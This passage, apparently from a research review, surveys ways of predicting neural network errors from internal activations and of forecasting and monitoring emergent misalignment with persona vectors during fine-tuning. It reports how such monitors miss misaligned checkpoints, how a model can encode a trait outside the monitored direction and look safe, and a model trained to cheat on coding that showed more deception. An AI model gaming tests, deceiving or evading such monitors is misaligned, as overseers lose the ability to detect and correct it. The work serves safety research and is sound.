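Agreement has a similar weakness, because models that share a flaw agree on the wrong answer. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) gives an example in which an ensemble of networks learned a curve and then extrapolated it beyond the training range. All of them continued in roughly the same straight line, so they agreed closely but were badly wrong. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that both kinds of method are unreliable because all their evidence comes from the model under test. It therefore adds a separate, more robust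 model as a reference.

### What internal measures add

An internal measure should predict generalization better than training loss and training error do, not just better than chance. Nakai and colleagues tested expected calibration error this way by removing the part of it that training loss and training error could predict. The remainder still correlated with the generalization gap on corrupted images (Ψ = 0.11). But when used to choose networks, it had a regret of 0.307, worse than the 0.195 for training loss alone. This comparison reversed when they dropped the loss limit, so the result is inconclusive, but it suggests that a correlation that remains after such a correction may not help in choosing networks.

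On Camelyon17, CelebA and CheXpert, the dispersion score ranked models much better than confidence or agreement did, which suggests that activations can contain information that a model's outputs don't show when it is confidently wrong. On CivilComments, however, the dispersion score ranked models almost exactly backwards, while confidence and agreement worked well. Without labels, a developer would not know which measure to trust. The CelebA and CheXpert results are also fragile, since each is based on 30 models and CelebA's test group has only 180 pictures.

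*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that internal measures can add information. The researchers trained five types of network on data such as CIFAR-10 with various settings, then tested how well the networks' activations could be used to classify images from new classes, such as those in CIFAR-100. Many networks had nearly identical accuracy on their original classes but transferred very differently. Transfer was worse when each class's activations varied along fewer of the directions that matter for telling classes apart. This effective dimension, calculated from in-distribution data alone, correlated with transfer far more strongly than in-distribution accuracy did.

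This relation runs opposite to the one reported by the prediction contest's winners, who associated compact clusters of activations with good generalization. Compact clusters may go with accuracy on the training classes but leave out details that new classes require. If so, compactness should be a good sign in a network used on its training classes and a bad sign in one used on new classes.

Chou and colleagues then applied their measures to 20 ImageNet architectures that are publicly available with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights always have the higher ImageNet accuracy. Where the older weights had a higher effective dimension and a higher value of a related measure, they also transferred better, so choosing by accuracy would have picked the worse network for transfer. An internal measure is most useful in such cases. But the two sets of weights came from different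 training recipes, which could have changed both the geometry and the transfer. The task also differs from the others in this section because the researchers trained a new classifier on labelled examples for each new set of classes. The results therefore concern how reusable a network's activations are, and do not establish that effective dimension predicts errors when the classes stay the same and the images change.

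## Predicting a language model's errors from features that cause its answers

The measures discussed so far help people choose between networks. Someone already using a language model instead wants to know whether its answer to a given input is right. According to *LLM Microscope* (2025), a model's activations at the first token (word or word fragment) of its output predict with about 75% accuracy whether the answer is correct. Here the possible confounders are properties of the inputs rather than training settings.

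Most studies evaluate these predictions by AUROC, the chance that a signal ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If a signal assigns 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 to three correct answers, and 0.6 and 0.3 to two incorrect ones, five of the six correct-incorrect pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6 ≈ 0.83.

A signal that predicts a language model's errors on familiar inputs may fail when the wording, language or format changes. Huang, Tao and colleagues argue in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) that the most robust signals are the features that cause the model's answers.

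### Information that a probe can read but the model may not use

A probe can be accurate because the probe itself has learned the task, even if the model contributes little. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same probes to predict these labels, which a probe can learn only by memorizing them.

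A linear probe had 97.2% accuracy on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer had 97.3% and 92.8%, so its accuracy on the real labels is much weaker evidence of what ELMo represents. Researchers still use such controls; for example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports each probe's AUROC minus that of a control probe.

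Passing this check shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses such information by removing it from the last layer. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from the activations, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

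| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, intact | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe identified the starts of phrases far better than guessing, which is right 59% of the time, yet removing that information did not hurt BERT's word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use the information in earlier layers. The comparison with random deletions matters most for parts of speech, where the procedure deleted 585 directions and random deletions alone caused much of the harm to word prediction.

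*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) explains one way a probe can read a property from a direction the model doesn't use. Ordinary regression tends to produce probes whose directions are ones along which the activations hardly vary. These directions can be enough to decode the property, but changing the activations along them has no effect on the output. In a toy transformer and in Llama-2-7B, the problem disappeared when the researchers penalized large probe weights and chose the penalty's strength based on the effect of interventions.

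*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B. The researchers split the activations into 16,384 features and ranked them in two ways, by alignment with the probe and by how strongly the model's true-or-false answer responded to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only in alignment with the probe and 1% for random features. Some of that difference is expected, because the shared features were chosen partly for their influence on the answer.

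### Swapping a causal variable between two inputs

Removing information can show that a model uses it, but not how. An interchange intervention tests a more specific hypothesis by copying some of the model's activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. Huang and colleagues applied this method to a task from *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023). The task is to determine whether an item's price lies between two bounds.

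The first step is to propose a causal model of how the network solves the task. Here it has two intermediate variables:

P = the price is above the lower bound

Q = the price is below the upper bound

The answer is yes if both are true. The next step is to take two questions, called the base and the source, and work out what should happen if the base had the source's value of Q.

| Question | Bounds | Price | P | Q | Answer |
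|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | $5 to $10 | $12 | true | false | no |
| Source | $3 to $9 | $7 | true | true | yes |
| Base with the source's Q | $5 to $10 | $12 | true | true | yes |

The last row is a prediction about the network. To test it, one has to know where the network stores Q, which may be spread over many activations. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and co-workers introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns the location. If Q lies along a single direction u of length 1, the swap is

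h_new = h_base + (u·h_source − u·h_base) u

where h is the list of activations at one layer and token. With u = (0.6, 0.8), h_base = (1, 2) and h_source = (4, 3), the two products are 2.2 and 4.8. The swap adds 2.6u to the base and gives (2.56, 4.08). This has the source's value along u and the base's value in the perpendicular direction. A variable that needs several directions (a subspace) works the same way.

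The search runs the rest of the network from h_new, compares the answer with the predicted one, and adjusts u to make the predicted answer more likely. It repeats this over thousands of pairs without changing the network's weights. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new pairs for which the swap produces the predicted answer. Huang and colleagues located P in layers 8 to 10 of their model and Q in layers 11 and 12, at the tokens for the whole-dollar part of the price.

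Wu and colleagues used the method to compare four causal models of Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model. All four models give the right answer to every question, so Alpaca's answers alone could not distinguish them. Two use boundary checks like P and Q, and their interchange accuracy matched or exceeded Alpaca's 85% accuracy on the task. The other two use the distance from the midpoint of the range or treat the range as a single unit. Their interchange accuracy peaked at about 72%, compared with about 60% expected from swapping random directions.

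### Counterfactual simulation and value probing

Huang and colleagues used the located variables to build two predictors of whether an answer is correct. Both start from a verified set of familiar questions that the model answered correctly and require no examples of wrong answers.

Counterfactual simulation copies an internal value from the new question into questions whose answers have been verified. Suppose the model says that $4 lies between $2 and $6. The experimenter copies its value for Q into 16 verified questions where P is true and Q is false. If the model reached its answer in the usual way, the copied value should change those answers to yes. The score is the share of answers that change as expected, such as 15/16 ≈ 0.94 or 9/16 ≈ 0.56. A low score suggests that the model did not compute Q in its usual way and may have made a mistake.

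Value probing trains a linear classifier on the verified questions to read the variable's value from its subspace, and uses the classifier's confidence as the score. If the classifier gives Q a 97% chance of being true, the answer is probably reliable. If it gives 55%, the activations lie near the boundary between the two values. Value probing needs no swaps, so it takes one run of the model, while counterfactual simulation needs another run for every verified question.

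### Five tasks under ten shifts

The main experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and five tasks: the price ranges, finding the name that occurs only once in a passage, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, and following an instruction not to reveal knowledge of Harry Potter. Each task had two shifts that lowered accuracy without changing what the model was supposed to do. Half of the test questions were ones the model had answered wrongly.

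On familiar inputs, ordinary probes at the last token of the prompt beat counterfactual simulation, with AUROCs of 0.955 versus 0.907 on price ranges and 0.940 versus 0.919 on the Harry Potter task. Under the shifts, counterfactual simulation usually beat the probes. The table shows seven of the ten shifts. For confidence, which is based on output token probabilities, the table reports whichever of four versions did best on each shift, an advantage a real user would not have.

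| Task and shift | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Probe on causal variable | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Unrepeated name, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| City's country, Japanese template | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.939 |
| City's country, examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
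| MMLU, misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter, reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on 8 of the 10 shifts and improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Changing the currency sign alone reduced the ordinary probe's AUROC on price ranges from 0.955 to 0.627. Confidence became less useful as the shift grew. When the prompt's example cities were all in Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and confidence predicted errors as well as counterfactual simulation did (AUROC 0.933 and 0.932). With examples from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and the AUROC of confidence fell to 0.739, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

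Confidence remained competitive on several tasks. It was clearly better on the longer Harry Potter passages and was within the margin of error on the reworded Harry Potter prompt and the Japanese template. On familiar MMLU questions, it scored 0.810, against 0.785 for counterfactual simulation. The only mechanism Huang and colleagues could specify for MMLU was how the model picks an option by its position, which leaves out the reasoning specific to each subject.

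The third and fourth columns use the same kind of probe at different places in the network, which helps separate the effect of the choice of feature from that of the choice of method. Averaged over the ten shifts, probes had an AUROC of 0.78 at the causal variable and 0.71 at the last token of the prompt. For MMLU and Harry Potter, the causal variable is at the last token, so the two columns nearly match. When the researchers reworded the unrepeated-name task, however, a probe on features outside the causal variable scored higher (0.749) than one on the causal variable (0.665).

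The near-perfect result for Chinese names calls for some caution. Scoring a swap in this task requires knowing whether the right name came first or second, and the method allows this order to be inferred from either the prompt or the model's answer. If the order is inferred from the prompt, the score uses the correct answer, which isn't available to confidence or probes.

### What the method assumes

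Counterfactual simulation needs a known mechanism. For the price task, the proposed mechanism is also a correct solution, so anyone who can extract the three numbers from the prompt can compute the answer without looking at the network's activations. Predicting errors would be more valuable on open-ended tasks, but their mechanisms are the hardest to specify. Huang and colleagues reply that partial knowledge of the mechanism can be enough, as with MMLU's multiple-choice format, and that automated tools may eventually propose mechanisms.

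The design of the ten shifts also favours causal features. Each shift changes only details that should be irrelevant to the task, so a model with a systematic solution could keep using it. The theorems on worst-case error rest on a similar assumption. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about shifts that lead a model to solve a task in a new way.

Huang and colleagues also compared interchange accuracy with AUROC for many candidate subspaces. On familiar inputs, the two rose together, but the relation disappeared as interchange accuracy approached 1. Some features in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right. In the price task, for example, a model could correctly compare the price with both bounds and then make a mistake in a later step.

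The relation between a feature's causal strength and how well it predicts errors is itself a correlation. The candidate features differed in layer, token and number of directions, and any of these could affect both quantities. For example, layer could be a confounder, as learning rate was in the earlier comparisons of sharpness and error.

### A test on computer code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tried both methods on a new problem, predicting when a language model correctly judges its own code. Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then judged with a single yes or no whether each program was correct. The researchers trained the predictors on one programming language and tested them on another, or trained them on competition problems (LiveCodeBench) and tested them on practical tasks (BigCodeBench).

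| Model and test | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, same language | 0.644 | 0.761 | 0.759 | 0.758 |
| Qwen3-Coder, new language | 0.643 | 0.668 | 0.728 | 0.728 |
| Qwen3-Coder, competition to practical | 0.552 | 0.480 | 0.453 | 0.485 |
| gpt-oss, same language | 0.542 | 0.774 | 0.808 | 0.713 |
| gpt-oss, new language | 0.536 | 0.668 | 0.691 | 0.646 |
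| gpt-oss, competition to practical | 0.598 | 0.478 | 0.572 | 0.599 |

The causal methods had a reliable advantage in only one of these settings, Qwen3-Coder with a new language. There, the value probe beat the best non-causal method for each pair of languages by an average of 0.042, with a 95% interval of 0.021 to 0.063. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better than the best non-causal method. Every predictor trained on competition problems and tested on practical tasks did worse than guessing for Qwen3-Coder.

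For Qwen3-Coder, the gain came from the learned subspace. Probing its values worked as well as swapping them, although value probing was usually the weaker method in Huang's study. Random subspaces with the same number of directions scored only 0.48 to 0.61 in new languages, so the small number of directions does not explain the advantage.

The results for gpt-oss separate causal control from prediction more clearly than Huang's early-layer examples do. In layers 17 to 21, swaps produced the intended judgement 91% to 95% of the time, but a value probe on the same subspaces scored 0.52 to 0.58 in new languages. In layers 11 and 13, where swaps worked 54% to 64% of the time, the probe scored 0.56 to 0.68. A subspace can therefore control a model's judgement without containing much information about whether the judgement is right.

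### Hard questions and confident mistakes

A signal can also get a high AUROC by separating easy questions from hard ones. Suppose a model writes ten programs for each of two problems, and gets nine right on the easy problem and one right on the hard problem. A signal that gives every easy-problem program a 1 and every hard-problem program a 0 has an AUROC of 0.90, counting ties as half, but is no better than guessing at which programs are right within either problem.

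Campos and colleagues found that, in new languages, all the trained methods for Qwen3-Coder had an AUROC of about 0.62 among programs for the same problem. The causal methods' advantage therefore came mainly from identifying problems on which the judgements were unreliable. To predict whether the program itself was correct, they also used a probe that read the activations before the model had written any code, which scored 0.891, and one that read them after the model had seen the finished program, which scored 0.886. Such signals can help decide which problems need testing, but are much less useful for choosing among several solutions.

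Another possible confounder is the model's opinion of its own answer. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) asked four models questions about mathematics and films, then asked each model whether its answer was correct. Lu compared wrong answers that a model confidently endorsed with right answers that it confidently rejected. A probe that tracks correctness should rank the rejected right answers higher. Probe directions fitted to correctness labels in one subject and tested in the other usually ranked the endorsed wrong answers higher, even though the fitting used no self-judgements.

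Lu's cases are a selected subset, so they don't show how often the problem arises in ordinary use. But they suggest that correctness probes may work worst on confident mistakes, where a warning would be most useful. Counterfactual simulation could share this weakness when the expected answer comes from the model's own output. If a model has firmly encoded the wrong value of Q, swapping that value will consistently change other answers, and the mistake will get a high score.

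### Prediction without a causal role

Huang and colleagues reason that only features the model uses can reliably indicate its behaviour. Results in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) complicate this view. The researchers found some directions that distinguish true from false statements across many subjects, and others that work in only one. They then steered Llama-8B by adding these directions to its activations while it answered factual questions. Most of the subject-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for the right answer, but the general direction, which predicted truth most broadly, reduced it. The effects were small, and the factual questions may have suited some of the subject-specific directions.

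The clearest counterexample comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), which returns to comparing whole networks. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. A network could classify the training data correctly by checking either that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses were equal or that the parentheses were properly nested. New strings such as "())(" have equal numbers of each but are not properly nested, so a network's answers on them show which rule it follows.

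Some networks had attention heads, which select which earlier tokens to use, that tracked where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones. Networks whose heads did this on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to new strings. This was true among both two-layer and three-layer networks, so depth alone does not explain it.

Li and colleagues then forced all heads to spread their attention evenly. Networks with one type of tracking head then broke the nesting rule more often, as expected if the heads help to carry it out. Networks with the other, more common type followed the rule more closely. The more common heads therefore predicted that a network would follow the rule, even though their attention was suppressing it.

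The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). Testing the heads on familiar data alone would have revealed little about their role under the shift. The study used tiny networks on an artificial task, and finding the pattern required training hundreds of them, which is impractical for large language models.

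## Persona vectors as forecasts of behaviour after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller dataset, can change how a language model answers questions unrelated to that dataset. Developers usually discover such changes by testing the finished model. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and co-workers proposed forecasting them from activations. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them).

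### Building a persona vector

The procedure, which Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) summarize in *Shifting the Gradient*, has four steps. For sycophancy they are:

1. Write pairs of opposite system prompts (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's question). One tells the model to flatter the user, and the other tells it to give an honest opinion.
2. Have a model answer a set of questions under both kinds of prompt. A second model acts as judge and discards answers that don't fit their prompt.
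3. Average the activations over all the tokens of the remaining answers, separately for the two groups and for each layer.
4. Subtract one average from the other:

v = mean activations with the trait − mean activations with its opposite

If there were two activations instead of thousands, subtracting an average of (1, 5) from an average of (4, 1) would give v = (3, −4). Dividing v by its length, 5, gives (0.6, −0.8).

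To measure how fine-tuning has moved a model, the researchers give the same questions to the original and the fine-tuned model and record the activations just before each answer begins. With v scaled to length 1,

shift = v · (average after fine-tuning − average before)

If the sycophancy vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the average activation moves from (2, 2) to (5, 1), the shift along the vector is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1.0, which forecasts more sycophancy. The shift can be calculated without generating or grading any answers, but only after fine-tuning.

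Another score works before any training. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula for a single training example:

score = v · (activations for the training answer − activations for the model's own answer)

The forecast for a dataset is the average score of its examples. A flattering training answer scores near zero if the model would have flattered the user anyway, because training on it would change little.

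### Correlations across datasets

Runjin Chen's team tested both scores on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). They used 24 fine-tuning datasets, in eight groups of three versions each. One version had ordinary answers and the other two had increasingly bad ones. Three groups displayed the traits openly, while the other five contained flaws such as wrong medical advice, insecure code or mistaken solutions to maths problems. To grade a trait, the team collected ten answers to each of 20 questions, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100.

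Across the fine-tuned models, the shift along a trait's vector had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.97 with the trait's score, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. But the models had different training data, so the dataset is a possible confounder. Bad data could move the activations along v and, separately, teach the behaviour. In this invented example, each dataset has three training runs:

| Training data | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
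|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | shift 1.0, score 5 | shift 1.1, score 3 | shift 1.2, score 4 |
| Flattering answers | shift 5.0, score 62 | shift 5.1, score 60 | shift 5.2, score 61 |

The correlation is 0.998 across all six runs but −0.5 within each dataset, another case of Simpson's paradox. In these runs, the shift identifies which dataset a model was trained on but doesn't help predict anything more about its behaviour.

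A baseline in the original paper suggests that the dataset accounts for part of the correlation between a model's shift along a trait's vector and its score for that trait. Shifts along a different trait's vector also correlated with the score, at 0.34 to 0.86. A dataset that damages a model broadly could shift it along several vectors and raise several traits. The matching vectors had stronger correlations overall, so they contain some information specific to their trait, but this difference could also come from the data, because some datasets target one trait more than others.

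The persona-vector experiments differ in how much they hold fixed:

| Comparison | What differs | Same training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Shift and trait score, across models | the dataset | no |
| Data score and later trait score, across datasets | the dataset | no |
| Ordinary and flawed versions of one dataset | the answers | same subject only |
| High- and low-scoring examples from one collection | which examples | same source only |
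| Steering a finished model | the added vector | yes |
| Steering during training | the added vector | yes |

One could check the first row directly by fine-tuning many copies of a model on one dataset with different random seeds, as Andriushchenko and colleagues did with 50 copies of BERT to test sharpness. The amount of training would also have to stay constant. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that broad misbehaviour usually increased as the loss on the narrow training data fell. A model that has learned bad data more thoroughly could therefore have both a larger shift and worse behaviour.

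Forecasts of behaviour after fine-tuning can be fairly good without using the target model's activations. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model read each fine-tuning dataset and rate how strongly and how broadly it encouraged misbehaviour. They combined these ratings with how common each type of failure was in other training runs and how often the target model showed it before fine-tuning. On new datasets and stronger models, the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.801. The dataset also explained more of the variation in outcomes than the model or the type of failure did. The AUROC is not directly comparable with the persona-vector correlations, but it sets a baseline that an internal signal should improve on.

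### Choosing examples within one dataset

Kowal's group tested the data score while holding the source of the data fixed. They took datasets in which half the examples were benign and half were flawed, and ranked every example by this score. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining the model weakened the trait. Training only on the top 10% to 20% sometimes produced a model that was more "evil" than one trained on the whole mixture.

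These are interventions on the training data, and they support using the score as a filter. They don't establish that the data affect behaviour through v, because the selected examples differ from the rest in many ways besides their score. The score became less reliable when the training data were very different from the questions used to grade the trait. For maths problems containing mistakes, Kowal and colleagues got better results from slower methods that estimate how each example would change the model's weights.

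Fine-tuning on data that strongly activates a persona feature does not always produce the associated behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated features linked to misbehaviour. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make models misbehave, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did.

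### Tests on unseen datasets

Much of the later work concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly. Betley and co-workers discovered it in 2025, when a model they had fine-tuned to write insecure code gave malicious answers to unrelated questions.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), Nghiem, Ho and colleagues rebuilt the "evil" vector and tested whether it could detect this change during training. They calibrated their monitors on four datasets and tested them on three others, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They counted a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned. Their own monitor used seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking.

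| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Size of the activation change, in any direction | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |

The total size of the activation change ranked the checkpoints slightly better than the persona vector did. Much of the persona vector's success may therefore come from measuring how far training has moved the model, regardless of direction. The seven directions together did better than either measure, and much better than seven random directions, which missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints.

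The test had 468 checkpoints but only three datasets. Two contained bad advice and caused misalignment, while the third contained number sequences and did not cause misalignment. A signal could do well just by distinguishing the advice datasets from the number sequences and tracking the progress of training.

Nghiem's group therefore ran a matched experiment on a fourth dataset, about extreme sports. They trained each model on either dangerous or safe answers to the same questions. Safe training moved the activations 72% as far as dangerous training did in Llama, and 65% as far in Qwen. Yet at most 0.46% of answers from any safely trained model were misaligned, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% after dangerous training. The seven-direction monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and had a false-alarm rate of 0.9%. The questions and the amount of training can't explain this result, but the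 answers differ and could affect the activations and the behaviour separately.

The monitor worked less well under new training conditions. After full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights instead of training a small add-on, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. One version missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model until the researchers recalibrated it on that model; it then missed 16.4%. Even recalibration did not make the monitor reliable for models that were misaligned at the start.

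It also gave little advance warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, it flagged four before the behaviour crossed the threshold, 16 at the same checkpoint and four afterwards. Nghiem and colleagues recommend it mainly as a low-compute way to decide when to run a full behavioural test.

### What steering adds

Steering means adding a multiple of a vector to a model's activations:

h_new = h + c·v

Runjin Chen's team found that a positive c strengthened the trait and a negative c weakened it, including in models that had acquired the trait through fine-tuning. The weights and training data are the same with and without the vector, so neither can confound the comparison. *PERSONA* (2026) extends this to the Big Five personality traits. Scores on a personality questionnaire rose roughly linearly with c for almost every vector.

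The team also tested "preventative steering", which adds the vector for an unwanted trait while the model is fine-tuned on bad data and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training doesn't have to change the weights as much to produce it. Grant's group repeated this with strongly "evil" data, and the trait's score was 91.7 without steering and 33.3 with it. Random vectors and sycophancy vectors of the same length left the score at 98% and 95% of its level without steering, so merely disturbing the activations during training isn't enough to lower the score much.

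These experiments show that changing activations along v can change the trait, and that v affects what a model learns from a given dataset. They don't show whether v mediates the differences between ordinary fine-tuned models. Adding v could induce a trait, and subtracting enough of it could suppress one, even if ordinary fine-tuning changes that trait through another mechanism.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) sets out the strongest causal interpretation. If fine-tuning adds a constant vector b to the activations, and b = αv for some number α, then fine-tuning is equivalent to steering. In general, however,

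b = αv + r

where r is the part of the change that is perpendicular to v. The shift measures α, and steering tests what adding more of v does. Neither reveals how much of the new behaviour comes from r. Interchange interventions, which copy values that occur naturally in one run into another, would come closer to answering this than adding an arbitrary amount of v.

Another approach is to remove the direction and see how much of the behaviour remains. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, did this in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a group of directions instead of a single one. To find these directions, Nadaf gave the model the same answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the directions could not come from differences in wording, as they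 might when the two groups of answers differ.

After ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice, 27.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. Removing the directions throughout training reduced this to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. But removing them from the fine-tuned model as it answered eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, with a 95% interval of 17% to 52%. Other directions may cause the rest, or removing the directions only after training may be a weaker intervention.

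The procedure that achieved complete prevention also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so it may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character. Nadaf also notes that the random directions did not necessarily account for as much of the model's activity as the removed directions.

Pushing against a direction during training can even backfire. Nadaf reports an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which subtracting the persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, though with only one run per condition. Runjin Chen's team had found that penalizing movement along the trait's vector worked poorly, apparently because training encoded the trait in other directions. A model monitored only along v could then look safe while acquiring the trait.

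### Side effects on ability and refusals

Subtracting a vector while a model answers can lower its general ability. Runjin Chen's team measured this with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and found that preventative steering preserved accuracy better. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested preventative steering on three models and found that MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series of steering strengths.

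The same steering changed how often models complied with harmful requests. When Tang's group applied the hallucination vector while training Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of one set of attacks fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, but the hallucination score was still 77.3. The steering therefore affected refusals far more than hallucination, which it was meant to prevent. With the sycophancy vector, the attack success rate on Llama rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller changes may be noise.

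Preventative steering can also block harmless learning. Grant's group trained a model on "evil" answers written entirely in capital letters to test whether it could learn the capitals without the evil. Ordinary training led to 99.4% capitals, but steering at the strength used above reduced this to 50.8%. Stronger steering prevented nearly all of the evil but also blocked the capitals.

These side effects make it harder to interpret steering causally. If adding v also changes refusals and writing style, those changes could partly explain the change in the trait. The random-vector control doesn't rule this out, because random directions may have none of these side effects.

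### Features linked to emergent misalignment

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for relevant directions without choosing the traits in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features, each with its own direction. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad data, ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activation had increased, and steered with the top 1,000.

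The feature with the strongest effect responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Its activation also separated all the aligned models from all the misaligned ones. That comparison pools models trained on correct and incorrect data, so it has the same confounding problem as the persona-vector correlations. The researchers had used some of those misaligned models to choose the feature, although they report that one misaligned model was enough to find it.

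The feature became more active when only 5% of the training data were bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health-advice data or 75% of the code data were bad. Wang and colleagues suggest that the feature could serve as an early warning. But the result would be the same if the feature responded to bad training data whether or not the behaviour changed. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems. That model also scored 0% on the main test but showed more deception on other tests, which supports the early-warning interpretation.

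Vetter's group repeated the search on four open models. For each model, they compared fine-tuning on harmful advice with fine-tuning on good advice about the same subject, so that features responding only to the subject would cancel out. They then steered with about 30 candidate features per model. Steering with one feature made 62% of Gemma 3 27B's answers misaligned, whereas fine-tuning on harmful advice had made at most 35% misaligned. Steering with random features from the same list of strongly shifted features had almost no effect.

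However, the size of a feature's shift during fine-tuning did not correlate with its effect under steering. Some features that shifted a lot had little effect on behaviour when steered, so a large shift is weak evidence of a causal role. The features that best induced misalignment were also not always good at suppressing it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, they did not restore good behaviour consistently across subjects. As in the heater example, a feature that can produce a behaviour is not necessarily responsible for an existing case of it.

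### New traits and changed personas

The standard procedure for building a persona vector doesn't work for every trait, because some models don't display certain traits even when prompted to. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that a vector from a related fine-tuned model can sometimes be used instead. It doesn't establish whether the resulting map of traits applies to other models or still holds after fine-tuning.

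The vector used for forecasting usually comes from the original model, so the forecast depends on the trait's direction staying similar after fine-tuning. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* describes how the direction for a trait such as assertiveness changes when a prompt gives the model a different persona. If fine-tuning changes the persona in a similar way, the original vector may become less accurate for the models that have changed most.

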